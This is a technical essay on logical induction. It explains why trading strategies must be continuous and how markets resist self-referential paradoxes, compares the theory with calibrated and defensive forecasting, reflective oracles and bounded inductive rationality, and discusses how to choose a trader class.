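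$$\xi(p) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } p < 1/2, \\ -1 & \text{if } p \ge 1/2, \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the listed price of $\chi_n$. It then waits until every plausible world gives $\chi_n$ the right truth value, and bets again.

The trader that runs the market's own program makes the same bets. Each one earns at least 50 cents and never puts more than 50 cents at risk, so this step trader exploits $\mathbb{P}$ too. (The proof follows from the definitions, and Garrabrant and colleagues give the idea informally.)

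The step trader needs almost no time because it doesn't run the market's program to compute the price. It only writes down $\chi_n$, which contains the program but not its output, and spends a few steps checking on its last bet. Without continuity, therefore, no computable market can satisfy the criterion, even if traders are limited to linear time.

Traders can't compute the exact price in advance because of the time limit, and they can't act on the exact price when the market lists it because their strategies must be continuous.

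A language that cannot describe prices gives only partial protection. Suppose that the sentences are about the lamp, and recall the process modelled on Putnam's argument, which lights the lamp on day $n$ exactly if a given method's price for this is below one half. The step trader wins at least 50 cents a day from that method. Without continuity, then, no method satisfies the universal criterion, even for sentences about a lamp. (This also follows from the definitions.)

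### A price at which the trader stops

Now let the order shrink to zero within one cent of the threshold. The trader buys one share at 49 cents or less, sells one at 51 cents or more, and follows a straight line in between:

$$\xi(p) = \max\Bigl(-1,\ \min\Bigl(1,\ \frac{0.50 - p}{0.01}\Bigr)\Bigr).$$

| Price of $\chi_n$ | Truth of $\chi_n$ | Step trader | Its profit | Continuous trader | Its profit |
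|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30¢ | true | buys 1 | 70¢ | buys 1 | 70¢ |
| 49.5¢ | true | buys 1 | 50.5¢ | buys 0.5 | 25.25¢ |
| 49.9¢ | true | buys 1 | 50.1¢ | buys 0.1 | 5.01¢ |
| 50¢ | false | sells 1 | 50¢ | does not trade | 0¢ |
| 50.1¢ | false | sells 1 | 50.1¢ | sells 0.1 | 5.01¢ |
| 70¢ | false | sells 1 | 70¢ | sells 1 | 70¢ |

If a trader's order changes continuously from buying to selling as the price changes, it must be zero at some price, and the market can list that price. Here, that price is 50 cents. The sentence is false at 50 cents, so it is overpriced by 50 cents, but the continuous trader neither buys nor sells.

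The market cannot list exactly 50 cents every day, however. All the sentences $\chi_n$ would then be false, and a trader that sold a share at any price would win 50 cents each time. To see what happens instead, add two more traders. One buys $b$ shares of $\chi_n$ whatever the price, and the other sells $s$ shares whatever the price. As long as the difference between $b$ and $s$ is at most one share, the three orders cancel when

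$$\frac{0.50 - p}{0.01} + b - s = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.50 + \frac{b-s}{100}.$$

With $b = 0.3$ and $s = 0.1$, the price is 50.2 cents and the sentence is false. The steady buyer loses about 15 cents, of which 5 go to the steady seller and 10 to the threshold trader. If the seller's order is the larger one, the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the seller loses. Whichever steady trader bets more loses money, and once it has used up its budget the price can cross to the other side. The threshold trader profits whenever the price is not exactly 50 cents. Its profits come from traders with limited budgets, so the price has to get closer and closer to 50 cents. (The example is a simplified version of the existence construction, worked out here.)

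Garrabrant and colleagues call the general theorem *paradox resistance*. For every rational threshold $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n^p) = p.$$

Suppose the threshold is 80 cents. A steady buyer gains about 20 cents when the sentence is true and loses about 80 when it is false, so she breaks even if four sentences in five are true. By the theorem on bias, the share of true sentences among the first $n$ comes arbitrarily close to 80 percent infinitely often. The price must therefore be just below 80 cents on most of those days and just above it on the rest, in a pattern that no efficient trader can exploit.

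### Clearing many prices at once

For a single sentence, the intermediate value theorem is enough to find a price at which a continuous trader stops trading. With several sentences, a trader's order for one may depend on the price of another. Suppose φ costs $p$ and ψ costs $q$, and a trader buys $q - 0.5$ shares of φ and $0.5 - p$ shares of ψ, where a negative number means a sale. We cannot set the price of φ first, because the trader's order for φ depends only on the price of ψ.

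The existence proof therefore applies Brouwer's theorem, which covers any number of sentences, to a map that raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells. In the example, this map leaves the two sentences' prices unchanged only when both are 50 cents.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist without giving a way to reach them. If we start at 60 cents for φ and 50 cents for ψ and apply the map repeatedly, we get

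$$(60, 50) \to (60, 40) \to (50, 30) \to (30, 30) \to (10, 50) \to (10, 90),$$

which moves away from the solution. This is one reason why MarketMaker, the routine that sets the prices, searches through price lists instead of adjusting them step by step.

For the step trader, the map has no fixed point, because it sends every price of $\chi_n$ below 50 cents to one dollar and every other price to zero.

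The proof uses continuity a second time, to replace the exact solution with rational prices. A strategy deals in finitely many sentences, so we need to consider only finitely many combinations of truth values. The trader's gain under each combination is a continuous function of the prices, so the largest of these gains is too. This largest gain is at most zero at the exact solution, so it is below the permitted $2^{-n}$ dollars at any prices close enough to that solution, and some of those prices are rational. For the trader that reacts within one cent of the threshold, a price that is off by $d$ dollars allows a gain of about $50d$ dollars. On day 10 the permitted gain is about a tenth of a cent, so the price of $\chi_{10}$ must be within about 0.002 cents of 50 cents.

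This second use of continuity shows the difficulty with one substitute that Garrabrant and colleagues mention, in which a strategy gives a range of acceptable trades. We could let the step trader accept any order at exactly 50 cents, from one share bought to one share sold. The market would list 50 cents and fill an order for nothing. Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which generalises Brouwer's, covers many such cases. But near misses are no longer good enough, since at 49.9999 cents the trader insists on a full share. A trader that buys when $p^2 < 1/2$ and sells when $p^2 > 1/2$ has its step at about 70.7 cents, which is an irrational price. The definition of a market would have to allow such prices. (The irrational case is derived here.)

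### Reading prices to finite precision

Garrabrant and colleagues take continuity to mean that a trader can see prices only with finite precision, so a small enough change in prices barely affects its trades. An early draft of theirs gives the same interpretation.

"Logical Induction" enforces continuity through the language in which traders write their formulas. It calls a formula in this language an *expressible feature*. For example, $\max(0, \varphi^{*6} - \psi^{*7})$ gives the amount by which the price of φ on day 6 exceeds the price of ψ on day 7, or 0 if the price of ψ is higher. If the prices are 50 and 20 cents, the formula gives 0.3. The language cannot include every continuous function of the prices, because no program can list them all, and the trading firm in the existence proof needs a list.

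Ordinary division would let traders write discontinuous formulas. The expression

$$\frac{\max(0,\ 0.5 - p)}{0.5 - p}$$

equals 1 when $p$ is below one half and 0 when $p$ is above it, so it contains the forbidden step. The language therefore allows only the reciprocal of a number that is at least 1. The early draft also lets a formula give names to its parts and reuse them, because some simple patterns would otherwise take too long to write out.

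No single degree of precision applies to all traders, or to one trader on all days. A trader can react within one cent of the threshold on day 1 and within $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, since it takes only about $n$ digits to write $2^{-n}$. This gives a sharper version of paradox resistance. Let $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ be any positive rational numbers that a polynomial-time program can write down. For all large enough $n$,

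$$\bigl|\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) - \tfrac12\bigr| < w_n.$$

Suppose this fails infinitely often. A trader watches for days when the price is at least $w_n$ away from 50 cents. On such a day it buys if the price is low and sells if it is high, up to a total of one share in open bets, and it shrinks its order to zero as the price approaches 50 cents. Every share it trades eventually earns almost 50 cents or more, and its open bets never risk more than a fixed amount. It would trade an unlimited number of shares and exploit the market. (This result is derived from the definitions.)

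With $w_n = 2^{-n}$, the price of $\chi_n$ must eventually be within $2^{-n}$ dollars of 50 cents. A fraction that close to one half, but not equal to it, has a denominator of at least $n$ binary digits. The market cannot list exactly 50 cents every day from some day on, so on infinitely many days its price must have a denominator at least that long. Anyone who reads the whole price can tell whether the sentence is true. A trader's formula can use the price too, but its reaction becomes negligible before it can distinguish the two sides of 50 cents.

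### What continuity costs

Many proofs about logical inductors begin with a trader that buys below one price and sells above another. To turn it into a genuine trader, Garrabrant and colleagues replace each yes-or-no test with a *continuous threshold indicator*:

$$\mathrm{Ind}_\delta(x > y) = \min\Bigl(1,\ \max\Bigl(0,\ \frac{x-y}{\delta}\Bigr)\Bigr).$$

The test for $x > y$ is 0 when $x$ is at most $y$ and rises linearly to 1 as $x$ increases from $y$ to $y$ + δ. The test for $x < y$ works the same way in the other direction.

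Take the proof that prices converge, and suppose that the price of φ keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. If the trader already holds $H$ shares, its order at price $p$ is

$$(1-H) \cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{0.05}(p < 0.45) \;-\; H \cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{0.05}(p > 0.55).$$

Suppose a continuous trader starts buying when the price falls below 45 cents and has bought a full share by the time it reaches 40. It starts selling above 55 cents and has sold everything by 60. If the price is 43 cents, then 40, 57 and 62, the trader buys 0.4 shares, buys another 0.6, sells 0.4 and sells the remaining 0.6. It pays 41.2 cents in total and receives 60, for a profit of 18.8 cents. The gap between the buying and selling prices lets the trader buy and sell gradually and still profit, so the theorem still holds, but its proof is longer.

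Self-knowledge is less exact. The *introspection* theorem concerns sentences such as "the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ is between $a$ and $b$", for any efficiently computable sequence $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$ Choose margins $\delta_n$ that a polynomial-time program can write down and that shrink to zero. There are then errors $\varepsilon_n$, also shrinking to zero, such that

$$\begin{aligned}
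\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) \in (a + \delta_n,\ b - \delta_n) \;&\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{P}_n\bigl(\text{“}a < \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) < b\text{”}\bigr) > 1 - \varepsilon_n, \\
\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) \notin (a - \delta_n,\ b + \delta_n) \;&\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{P}_n\bigl(\text{“}a < \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) < b\text{”}\bigr) < \varepsilon_n.
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the bounds are 60 and 80 cents and the margin is one cent. If the price of $\varphi_n$ is 70 cents, the market assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that the price is within the bounds. If the price is 82 cents, that probability is near 0. The theorem guarantees nothing at 80.5 cents, which is less than one cent from the upper bound.

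A different remedy for the paradox would not remove this gap. The sentence "the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ is below 50 cents" is provably equivalent to $\chi_n$. If a market priced the two alike and were always nearly certain of the truth about the first, it would price $\chi_n$ near a dollar whenever that price was below 50 cents, which is impossible whatever traders the market faces. (This argument is the report's own.) A logical inductor can still estimate its own price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its expected value for its current price of $\varphi_n$ gets arbitrarily close to the price itself. For $\chi_n$, it correctly expects a price of about 50 cents, without knowing which side of 50 cents the price will be on.

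Trust in future prices needs the same caution, so the self-trust theorem replaces a sharp condition with a quantity that rises gradually as the price passes a threshold. Let $\varphi_n$ say that its own price on a later day $f(n)$ will be below 50 cents. If that price will be at least 50 cents, $\varphi_n$ is false, so a logical inductor comes to price the conjunction of $\varphi_n$ and this condition near zero. A rule that required at least 50 percent confidence in $\varphi_n$ given the condition would be wrong. The gradual version requires almost nothing here, because the later price will be so close to 50 cents that the quantity barely rises above zero.

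The published definition also requires more continuity than the existence proof uses. When MarketMaker sets the prices for day $n$, the earlier prices are already fixed, so trading formulas need to be continuous only in the prices of day $n$. The budget-enforcing routine already makes yes-or-no decisions based on past prices, since it cancels a trader's orders once the trader has overspent.

We could therefore let traders use step functions of past prices, and markets that these traders cannot exploit would still exist. We inferred this from the existence proof. The criterion would become stricter, because a trader on day $n+1$ could look up whether the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ was below 50 cents and bet on the answer. This would force the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n+1$ towards 1 or 0. With continuous formulas a trader generally cannot do this, because the day-$n$ price was too close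 to 50 cents. Requiring continuity in past prices therefore allows the price of $\chi_n$ to stay away from 0 and 1 on day $n+1$, even though the recorded day-$n$ price settles whether $\chi_n$ is true.

### Random forecasts and continuous tests

Statisticians studying weather forecasts met the same obstacle. In 1985 David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic forecasting method can be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. In Dawid's example, it rains on every day when the forecast probability of rain is below one half, and on no other day. At least one of these two groups of days is infinite, and the forecasts in it are wrong by at least 50 percentage points on average.

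Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra (1998) avoided this result by letting the forecaster randomize her forecast. On any sequence of outcomes, their method is calibrated to within an arbitrarily small error, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The opponent may know the method and all past forecasts, but must choose today's weather without seeing today's random draw.

Suppose a market lists a sentence at 49.9 or 50.1 cents with equal probability, independently of whether the sentence is true. The step trader buys at the lower price and sells at the higher one. If the sentence is true, a purchase gains 50.1 cents and a sale loses 49.9 cents. If it is false, a purchase loses 49.9 cents and a sale gains 50.1 cents. The trader's average profit is a tenth of a cent in both cases, and the market can make the total profit over all days negligible by narrowing the gap between the two prices from day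 to day. The trader's actual order still jumps, but its average order changes continuously with the probability of the lower price and is zero when that probability is one half.

Random forecasting does not help with a sentence about the drawn price itself. If $\chi_n$ is true exactly when the draw is 49.9 cents, the step trader wins about 50 cents every time, by this report's own calculation. The draw is not hidden in a computable market either, since any pseudorandom numbers the market uses are part of its program, and the theory can prove what they are. Random forecasting is therefore an alternative standard to logical induction. It allows sharper tests of the forecasts, but it requires assuming that the facts do not depend on the draw.

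Sham Kakade and Foster (2004) kept the forecasts deterministic and weakened the tests. Let $p_i$ be the forecast for day $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. They showed that some deterministic method achieves

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \le n} w(p_i)\,(y_i - p_i) = 0$$

for every continuous function $w$ and every sequence of outcomes. In Dawid's example, the method can give forecasts that approach one half from both sides, with rain on about half of the days. A continuous $w$ gives nearly the same weight to the two sides, so the errors cancel. The weights in the theorem on bias for logical inductors are continuous for the same reason, but a logical inductor may wait a very long time for its outcomes, and its average error need not converge.

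*Defensive forecasting*, which Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced in 2005, is closer still. Before each forecast, a sceptic announces how many tickets $S(p)$ he would buy at every price $p$, where $S$ is continuous. If $S(p) = 0$ for some $p$, the forecaster chooses that $p$. If the sceptic would buy at every price, she chooses 1, and if he would sell at every price, she chooses 0. In each case his gain,

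$$S(p)\,(y - p),$$

is zero or negative whatever the weather turns out to be. The sceptic's capital therefore never grows on any sequence of outcomes, and his strategy may combine many different tests.

MarketMaker does much the same thing for a single sentence, so this is essentially the logical induction standard in a simpler setting. Logical induction needs Brouwer's theorem instead of the intermediate value theorem because it has to price many sentences at once. It also has to track each trader's net worth in all plausible worlds, instead of settling the account every evening, because outcomes may arrive late or never.

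### Randomising only at the threshold

A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. When asked whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, it answers yes if the probability is greater and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random.

Consider a program that asks an oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were greater than one half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were smaller, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. Both are contradictions, so the probability is exactly one half, and the oracle answers yes half of the time. The proof that consistent answers exist for all programs at once uses Kakutani's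 theorem, which applies because the oracle can answer yes with any probability when a program's probability is exactly at the threshold.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses a reflective oracle to fix a defect of Solomonoff's mixture, which does not belong to the class of computable predictors it is compared with. With an ordinary deterministic oracle, the same problem recurs at a higher level, because the best predictor still needs more than that oracle can provide. With a reflective oracle, the class contains a predictor that does as well as every member, including itself, up to a bounded loss that depends on the length of the competitor's shortest description. This predictor needs the oracle, which is not computable, although Kusum notes that some reflective oracles are limit computable.

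The predictor can also learn a rule that covers only part of the data. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Kusum constructs a competitor that applies the rule to the even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts for the odd ones. The two have the same losses on the odd bits, so the predictor's total loss on the even bits can exceed the competitor's by only a bounded amount.

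Kusum derives a calibration property for every sequence from the same kind of comparison. This is consistent with Oakes and Dawid because the competitors in these comparisons receive the predictor's forecasts as streams of ever better rational approximations. A program that receives a real number in this form can compute only continuous functions of it, because it must start to answer after reading finitely many approximations. Dawid's test at one half is discontinuous, so the competitors cannot compute it. (The connection with Dawid's example is our own.) The competitors are again limited to finite precision, though for a different reason. The standard is an alternative to logical induction, because it scores forecasts of observed bits by their log loss and does not use proofs or plausible worlds.

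*Oracle induction* combines a bounded version of the oracle with a market. Prices are probabilities over strings of bits, and a trader stakes a dollar on a condition, which it may choose at random. If the market gives the condition probability 0.25, the trader gains three dollars when the condition holds and loses its dollar otherwise. The market's probabilities are roughly a weighted average of what the traders recommend. Those recommendations may depend on the market's probabilities, so the definition is circular, but the oracle makes it consistent.

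Traders in this market may use yes-or-no tests, because the oracle smooths the tests at the threshold. No trader within the chosen time limit exploits the market, but it is unclear whether the market has all the properties of a logical inductor. A trader can lose at most one dollar a day. Almost all the traders in the proofs about logical inductors fit this limit, but at least two would need new versions. There is also a conjecture that each criterion accepts some market that a polynomial-time trader of the other kind can exploit. One reason to expect this is that a trader that chooses conditions at random can spread its dollar over more sentences than an ordinary trader has time to write down. If the conjecture is true, the two ways of handling the threshold lead to different criteria, and neither implies the other.

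## Whether different choices give equally good standards of reasoning

A pluralist about logical induction holds that the criterion for polynomial-time traders is one of many standards that a reasoner could equally well adopt. The argument has three premises:

1. Many choices of trader class, deductive process and trading formulas give a criterion that some computable market satisfies and that implies similar theorems.
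2. Nothing in the framework selects one of these choices.
3. Standards that nothing selects between are equally defensible.

The argument is a reconstruction, but Garrabrant and colleagues nearly state its first two premises. They treat polynomial time as one option among many, and they write that the framework needs only a way to list traders and a way to list proven sentences.

### How far the choices agree

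The proof that logical inductors exist works for every deductive process and every class of traders that an algorithm can list. Many theorems about logical inductors keep their wording but guarantee different things when the class changes. For example, provability induction covers fewer sequences when the class is weaker. Some theorems fail for very weak classes.

Two trader classes with computable lists never conflict. We can merge their lists by taking traders from each in turn, and the existence proof then gives a market that withstands both classes. The same works for any finite number of classes, although it cannot work for all of them at once, since there is no strictest class. A reasoner who hears that she should satisfy two of these criteria can satisfy both. (This follows from the existence proof.)

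Deductive processes can conflict. For example, no market is a logical inductor both for the process that reports the lamp lit every day and for the one that reports it dark. Even two processes that are complete for the same theory can conflict, because a market may price sentences at zero as soon as a fast process refutes them, and a trader can then buy them at that price while a slow process still leaves them open. Pluralism about deductive processes therefore concerns standards that a reasoner sometimes cannot meet together, whereas pluralism about trader classes concerns how demanding a standard to adopt.

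### The case for polynomial time

The definition leaves the trader class open, but one reason to prefer polynomial time is that it does not depend on the details of the computer. A Turing machine with two tapes can check whether a text of $n$ symbols reads the same backwards in about $n$ steps, while a machine with one tape needs about $n^2$, so a class of linear-time traders depends on how many tapes they have. A one-tape machine can simulate $t$ steps of any two-tape machine in about $t^2$ steps, and since the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial, this extra time does not change which traders count as polynomial-time.

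Polynomial time is also the smallest class with this kind of stability. Suppose that the class contains the linear-time traders and that we may always square a permitted time limit. Then it must permit

$$n,\quad n^2,\quad n^4,\quad n^8,\quad n^{16},\ \ldots$$

and these limits eventually overtake every polynomial. So the class contains all the polynomial-time traders. This is a reason to reject a limit of $n^2$ steps, which otherwise looks just as natural. (The argument applies standard facts about running times to traders.)

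The stability of polynomial time across models of computation is not a reason to reject larger classes, because exponential time is stable too. Squaring $2^{n^c}$ gives $2^{2n^c}$, which is still within an exponential-time limit. Exponential-time traders also have the closure property that lets polynomial-time traders enforce the price of the $n^2$th theorem by day $n$, since replacing $n$ by $n^2$ in $2^{n^c}$ gives $2^{n^{2c}}$. The stability of polynomial time also has an apparent exception, because a quantum computer could factor large numbers in polynomial time, and nobody knows how to do this on a conventional computer.

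Garrabrant and colleagues partly credit a 2013 essay in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that questions about logical uncertainty require complexity theory. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but nobody can carry out the calculation. An account of belief that ignores the difficulty of calculating would treat anyone who knows the rules as knowing the answer. This is a good reason to limit the traders, but it doesn't determine where the limit should be. In a 2016 blog post, *Stuff That's Happened*, Aaronson recommended logical induction as a way to assign probabilities to claims about extremely remote digits of π. He mentioned the polynomial limit without discussing alternatives.

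### The day number as a clock

In logical induction, the running time is polynomial in $n$, the number of the day, whereas in complexity theory $n$ is usually the length of the input, such as the number of digits in two numbers that a program multiplies. A day has no fixed length, so a market may compute for a second on day 5 and for a century on day 6.

Suppose Ann and Ben run the same program and watch the same proofs arrive. Ann numbers every price list, while Ben numbers only the lists for days 4, 16, 256 and so on. If Ann's lists satisfy the polynomial-time criterion, then by the theorem on sparse days Ben's satisfy the exponential-time criterion, even though Ann has the same list as Ben on each of those days.

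When traders run in polynomial time, no logical inductor can price the self-referential sentences $\chi_n$ within a fixed polynomial number of steps. So if we set the length of each day by counting the reasoner's own steps, and required her to price every sentence she is asked about on day $n$ within, say, $n^2$ steps, she could not satisfy the criterion.

A defender of the polynomial-time limit on traders could instead define day $n$ to end when someone has checked every possible proof of at most $n$ characters. The day number would then have a definite meaning, but one that depends on the proof system, and two systems for the same theory can need proofs of very different lengths for the same theorem.

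### Any finite stretch of prices

Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to zero on day 23 and leaving prices on all other days unchanged.

To see why, suppose $\mathbb{P}$ and $\mathbb{P}'$ agree from day $N$ on, and a trader exploits $\mathbb{P}'$. We define a new trader for $\mathbb{P}$ that does nothing before day $N$ and then places the same orders as the original. Where those orders depend on a price from before day $N$, the new trader uses the price from $\mathbb{P}'$, which its program contains as a constant. This sketch assumes that each early price list has only finitely many nonzero prices, as in the market from the existence proof. The two traders' net worths differ only by the result of the original trader's trades before day $N$. Those trades involve a fixed number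 of shares, so the difference is bounded, and the new trader exploits $\mathbb{P}$.

A reasoner who lives for 30,000 days, or about 82 years, could price "1+1=2" at 10 cents and its negation at 95 cents throughout her life. If we extended her price lists by running the existence construction from day 30,001, the whole sequence would satisfy the polynomial-time criterion. With a different list of traders, it would satisfy the exponential-time criterion. The universal criterion also allows these prices, since a method can use them for the first 30,000 days whatever it receives from the deductive process.

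No finite record of prices can therefore show that a reasoner violates any of these criteria, so they are equally uninformative as tests of such a record. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, makes the related criticism that the theory so far gives no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and no effective estimates of how much computation the reasoner will need.

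The market from the existence proof satisfies a stronger condition that does apply to finite records. TradingFirm gives trader number $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars the weight $2^{-k-b}$. The firm's net worth is at least this weight times the trader's net worth, minus 2 dollars, and it never exceeds one dollar. So if $G$ is the trader's net worth in any plausible world,

$$2^{-k-b} \cdot G - 2 \le 1, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad G \le 3 \cdot 2^{k+b}.$$

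Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 10 cents, the proof arrives on day 11, and the trader that buys one share a day is number 5 on the list, so the firm includes it from day 5. The trader risks 60 cents before the proof arrives, so a budget of one dollar is enough, and it can never make more than $3 \cdot 2^6 = 192$ dollars. Since it makes 90 cents on every share, the price cannot stay at 10 cents beyond day 217.

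If the same trader is number 25 on the list, the bound is about 201 million dollars, and the price could stay at 10 cents for over 600,000 years without violating it. We could make the bound part of the standard, and the standard would then apply to finite records. But we would have to choose an order for the traders, and nothing in the framework selects one. (The bound and the example are worked out from the existence proof.)

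### Universal machines and priors

Solomonoff induction involves a similar choice. Its mixture gives more weight to predictors with shorter programs, and a program's length depends on the programming language, or *universal machine*. If 1,000 extra bits are enough to translate any program from one language into the other, changing the language reduces a predictor's weight by a factor of at most $2^{1000}$. This adds at most 1,000 bits to the bound on the mixture's total loss.

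A loss of 1,000 bits hardly matters over a billion predictions, but a guarantee that allows it is useless over 100, because a forecaster who always says 50 percent loses only 100 bits in total. The choice of language, much like the order of the list of traders, can therefore greatly affect the quality of predictions in the short run, although it is harmless in the long run.

Choosing a trader class resembles a Bayesian's choice of which hypotheses get a prior probability above zero. A trader outside the class may win unlimited money, so no constant bounds the loss from leaving it out.

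Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 70 percent of the time. One person gives the biased hypothesis a prior probability of 1/2, another gives it 1/100 and a third gives it zero. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.7^{70} \cdot 0.3^{30}}{0.5^{100}} \approx 3{,}700.$$

The first two people now give the biased hypothesis probabilities of about 99.97 and 97 percent, while the third still gives it zero. Evidence reduces the effect of unequal prior weights, but it cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero.

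The laws of probability permit all three priors, but few people would think the third is as reasonable as the others, since she has no reason to be certain that the coin is fair. This is a problem for the pluralist argument, because "nothing selects" has two meanings. If it means that nothing in the formal framework selects a choice, the premise is true, but it does not follow that all the choices are equally defensible. If it means that there is no reason of any kind to prefer one, the conclusion is more plausible, but the pluralist then has to answer the case for polynomial time. That case gives a good reason to prefer polynomial time to quadratic time, but not to exponential time.

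One might use truth to choose between standards of reasoning. Gaifman and Snir proposed in 1982 that a probability function over a language containing arithmetic should give every arithmetical truth probability 1, which fixes the probability of every arithmetical sentence. But Mercier and colleagues prove that no formula of arithmetic can define such a function. If one could, the sentences with probability 1 would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The function is therefore much further from being computable than $\mathbb{P}_\infty$, which is uncomputable but which some program can approximate in the limit.

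### Randomness and the choice of gamblers

The mathematical theory of randomness has involved a similar choice for decades. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets at even odds on the successive bits of a sequence, never staking more than she has. The sequence is random if no gambler in a chosen class can make unlimited money.

| Definition | Gamblers that must not succeed | Can a computable sequence be random? |
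|---|---|---|
| Martin-Löf | Those whose capital a program can approximate from below | No |
| Schnorr | Computable gamblers whose capital infinitely often exceeds some computable, unbounded rate of growth | No |
| Polynomial-time | Those that compute their stakes in time polynomial in the number of bits so far | Yes |

If a program generates the sequence, a gambler who can run that program can stake everything on the right bit each time, doubling her money with every bet. Martin-Löf's and Schnorr's definitions of randomness therefore exclude every computable sequence. A polynomial-time gambler may not have time to run the program, so some computable sequences are random when only polynomial-time gamblers are considered. For a similar reason, a computable market can prevent exploitation by all polynomial-time traders but not by all computable ones.

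Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use a still simpler test without bets, which goes back to Richard von Mises, Abraham Wald and Alonzo Church. A program selects infinitely many rounds in advance, and the average payoff on those rounds must approach the stated mean. They note that researchers generally regard this notion as quite weak. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a sequence can pass every test in such a collection even though it always has at least as many ones as zeros so far, an imbalance from which a gambler could make money.

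Claus-Peter Schnorr proposed his definition in 1971 because he thought Martin-Löf's tests were not effective enough. People can often avoid this dispute by saying which gamblers they mean. A cryptographer who wants a sequence to look random to anyone with a realistic computer has a good reason to use polynomial-time gamblers. Someone who wants a sequence to obey every effective law of probability has a good reason to use Martin-Löf's definition.

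Leaving the choice of criterion open is harder for standards of reasoning than for definitions of randomness, because calling a person irrational criticises her, whereas calling a sequence non-random only classifies it. If she satisfies one criterion and fails another, she can reasonably ask which one applies to her.

### Resources and evidence

One answer is that the trader class and the deductive process describe a reasoner's situation. Two doctors with different test results may rightly give the same diagnosis different probabilities while following the same theory of evidence. Similarly, there could be a single standard of bounded reasoning under which the right probabilities depend on what someone has learned and how much she can compute. Different criteria would then apply to different reasoners, and the pluralist would be wrong to treat those criteria as rival standards.

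Treating the deductive process as a source of evidence works fairly well. A reasoner does not choose what her sensor reports, and the universal criterion requires her method to succeed whatever evidence she receives. Choosing axioms is less like receiving evidence. If she adds "PA is inconsistent" to what she counts as proven, she can still satisfy the criterion, because it is defined relative to whatever the process lists. We need a separate account of which axioms she is entitled to accept.

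The trader class is a poor description of a reasoner's resources, because it limits only the traders that bet against the reasoner. A reasoner restricted to polynomial time fails the criterion for polynomial-time traders, since one of those traders can run the reasoner's program. If rationality requires only what a reasoner can do, this criterion cannot be the standard of rationality for such a reasoner.

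How serious this objection is depends on how much more computation a reasoner needs than her critics. Oesterheld and colleagues answer this question for a related theory, which sets a standard for choices instead of prices.

### Bounded inductive rationality

In their theory, an agent faces a set of options on each day $t$. She picks one, estimates its reward as $\alpha_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* also recommends an option each day and promises a reward $h_t$. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent boundedly rational if she meets two conditions. She must not overestimate her rewards on average in the long run:

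$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t \le T} (\alpha_t - r_t) \le 0.$$

She must also have a reason to reject any hypothesis that keeps promising more than she expects. She tests a hypothesis by following its recommendation on some set of days $M$. If it promises more than her own estimate on infinitely many days, its record

$$\sum_{t \in M,\ t \le T} (r_t - h_t)$$

must fall without limit as $T$ runs through those days.

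Suppose an agent chooses every day between 60 cents and a bet that pays a dollar if some remote binary digit of π is 1. One hypothesis always recommends the 60 cents and promises exactly that, so its record is always zero and she can reject it only finitely often. From some day on, she must therefore estimate that she will earn at least 60 cents, and because she does not overestimate, she must earn at least that much on average. If she cannot predict the digits, the bet earns about 50 cents on average, so she has to take the 60 cents on almost all days.

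The definition works for any set of hypotheses, and the choice is explicit. Oesterheld and colleagues mention all computable hypotheses and all programs of 8 megabytes as possible choices. They think the set should contain every hypothesis the agent is willing to consider, just as a Bayesian's prior gives positive probability to such hypotheses. They mostly use hypotheses that run in at most a constant times $g(t)$ steps, for some function $g$.

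They build an agent for such a class by holding an auction every day. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but no more than its current wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. On day $n$, hypothesis $i$ also gets an allowance, such as $1/(n i^2)$. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so even one that has lost all its money eventually gets another chance. The total allowance on day $n$ is about $1.64/n$, so the average loss from giving these chances tends to zero.

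This agent needs more computing power than her hypotheses. She runs in a constant times $g(t) \cdot q(t)$ steps, where $q$ can grow as slowly as one likes, as long as it is unbounded and easy enough to compute. For example, $q(t)$ could be $\log_2 \log_2 t$, which is still below 5 on day one billion.

She cannot do without this extra power. Suppose that she always has two options and always estimates less than 1, and that she runs within the same limit as the hypotheses. Then some hypothesis can run her program, recommend the option she will not choose, and promise a reward of 1. She rejects it every day but never tests it, because she never follows its advice. Its record stays at zero, so she violates the criterion. (Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general version. This argument is reconstructed from their definitions.)

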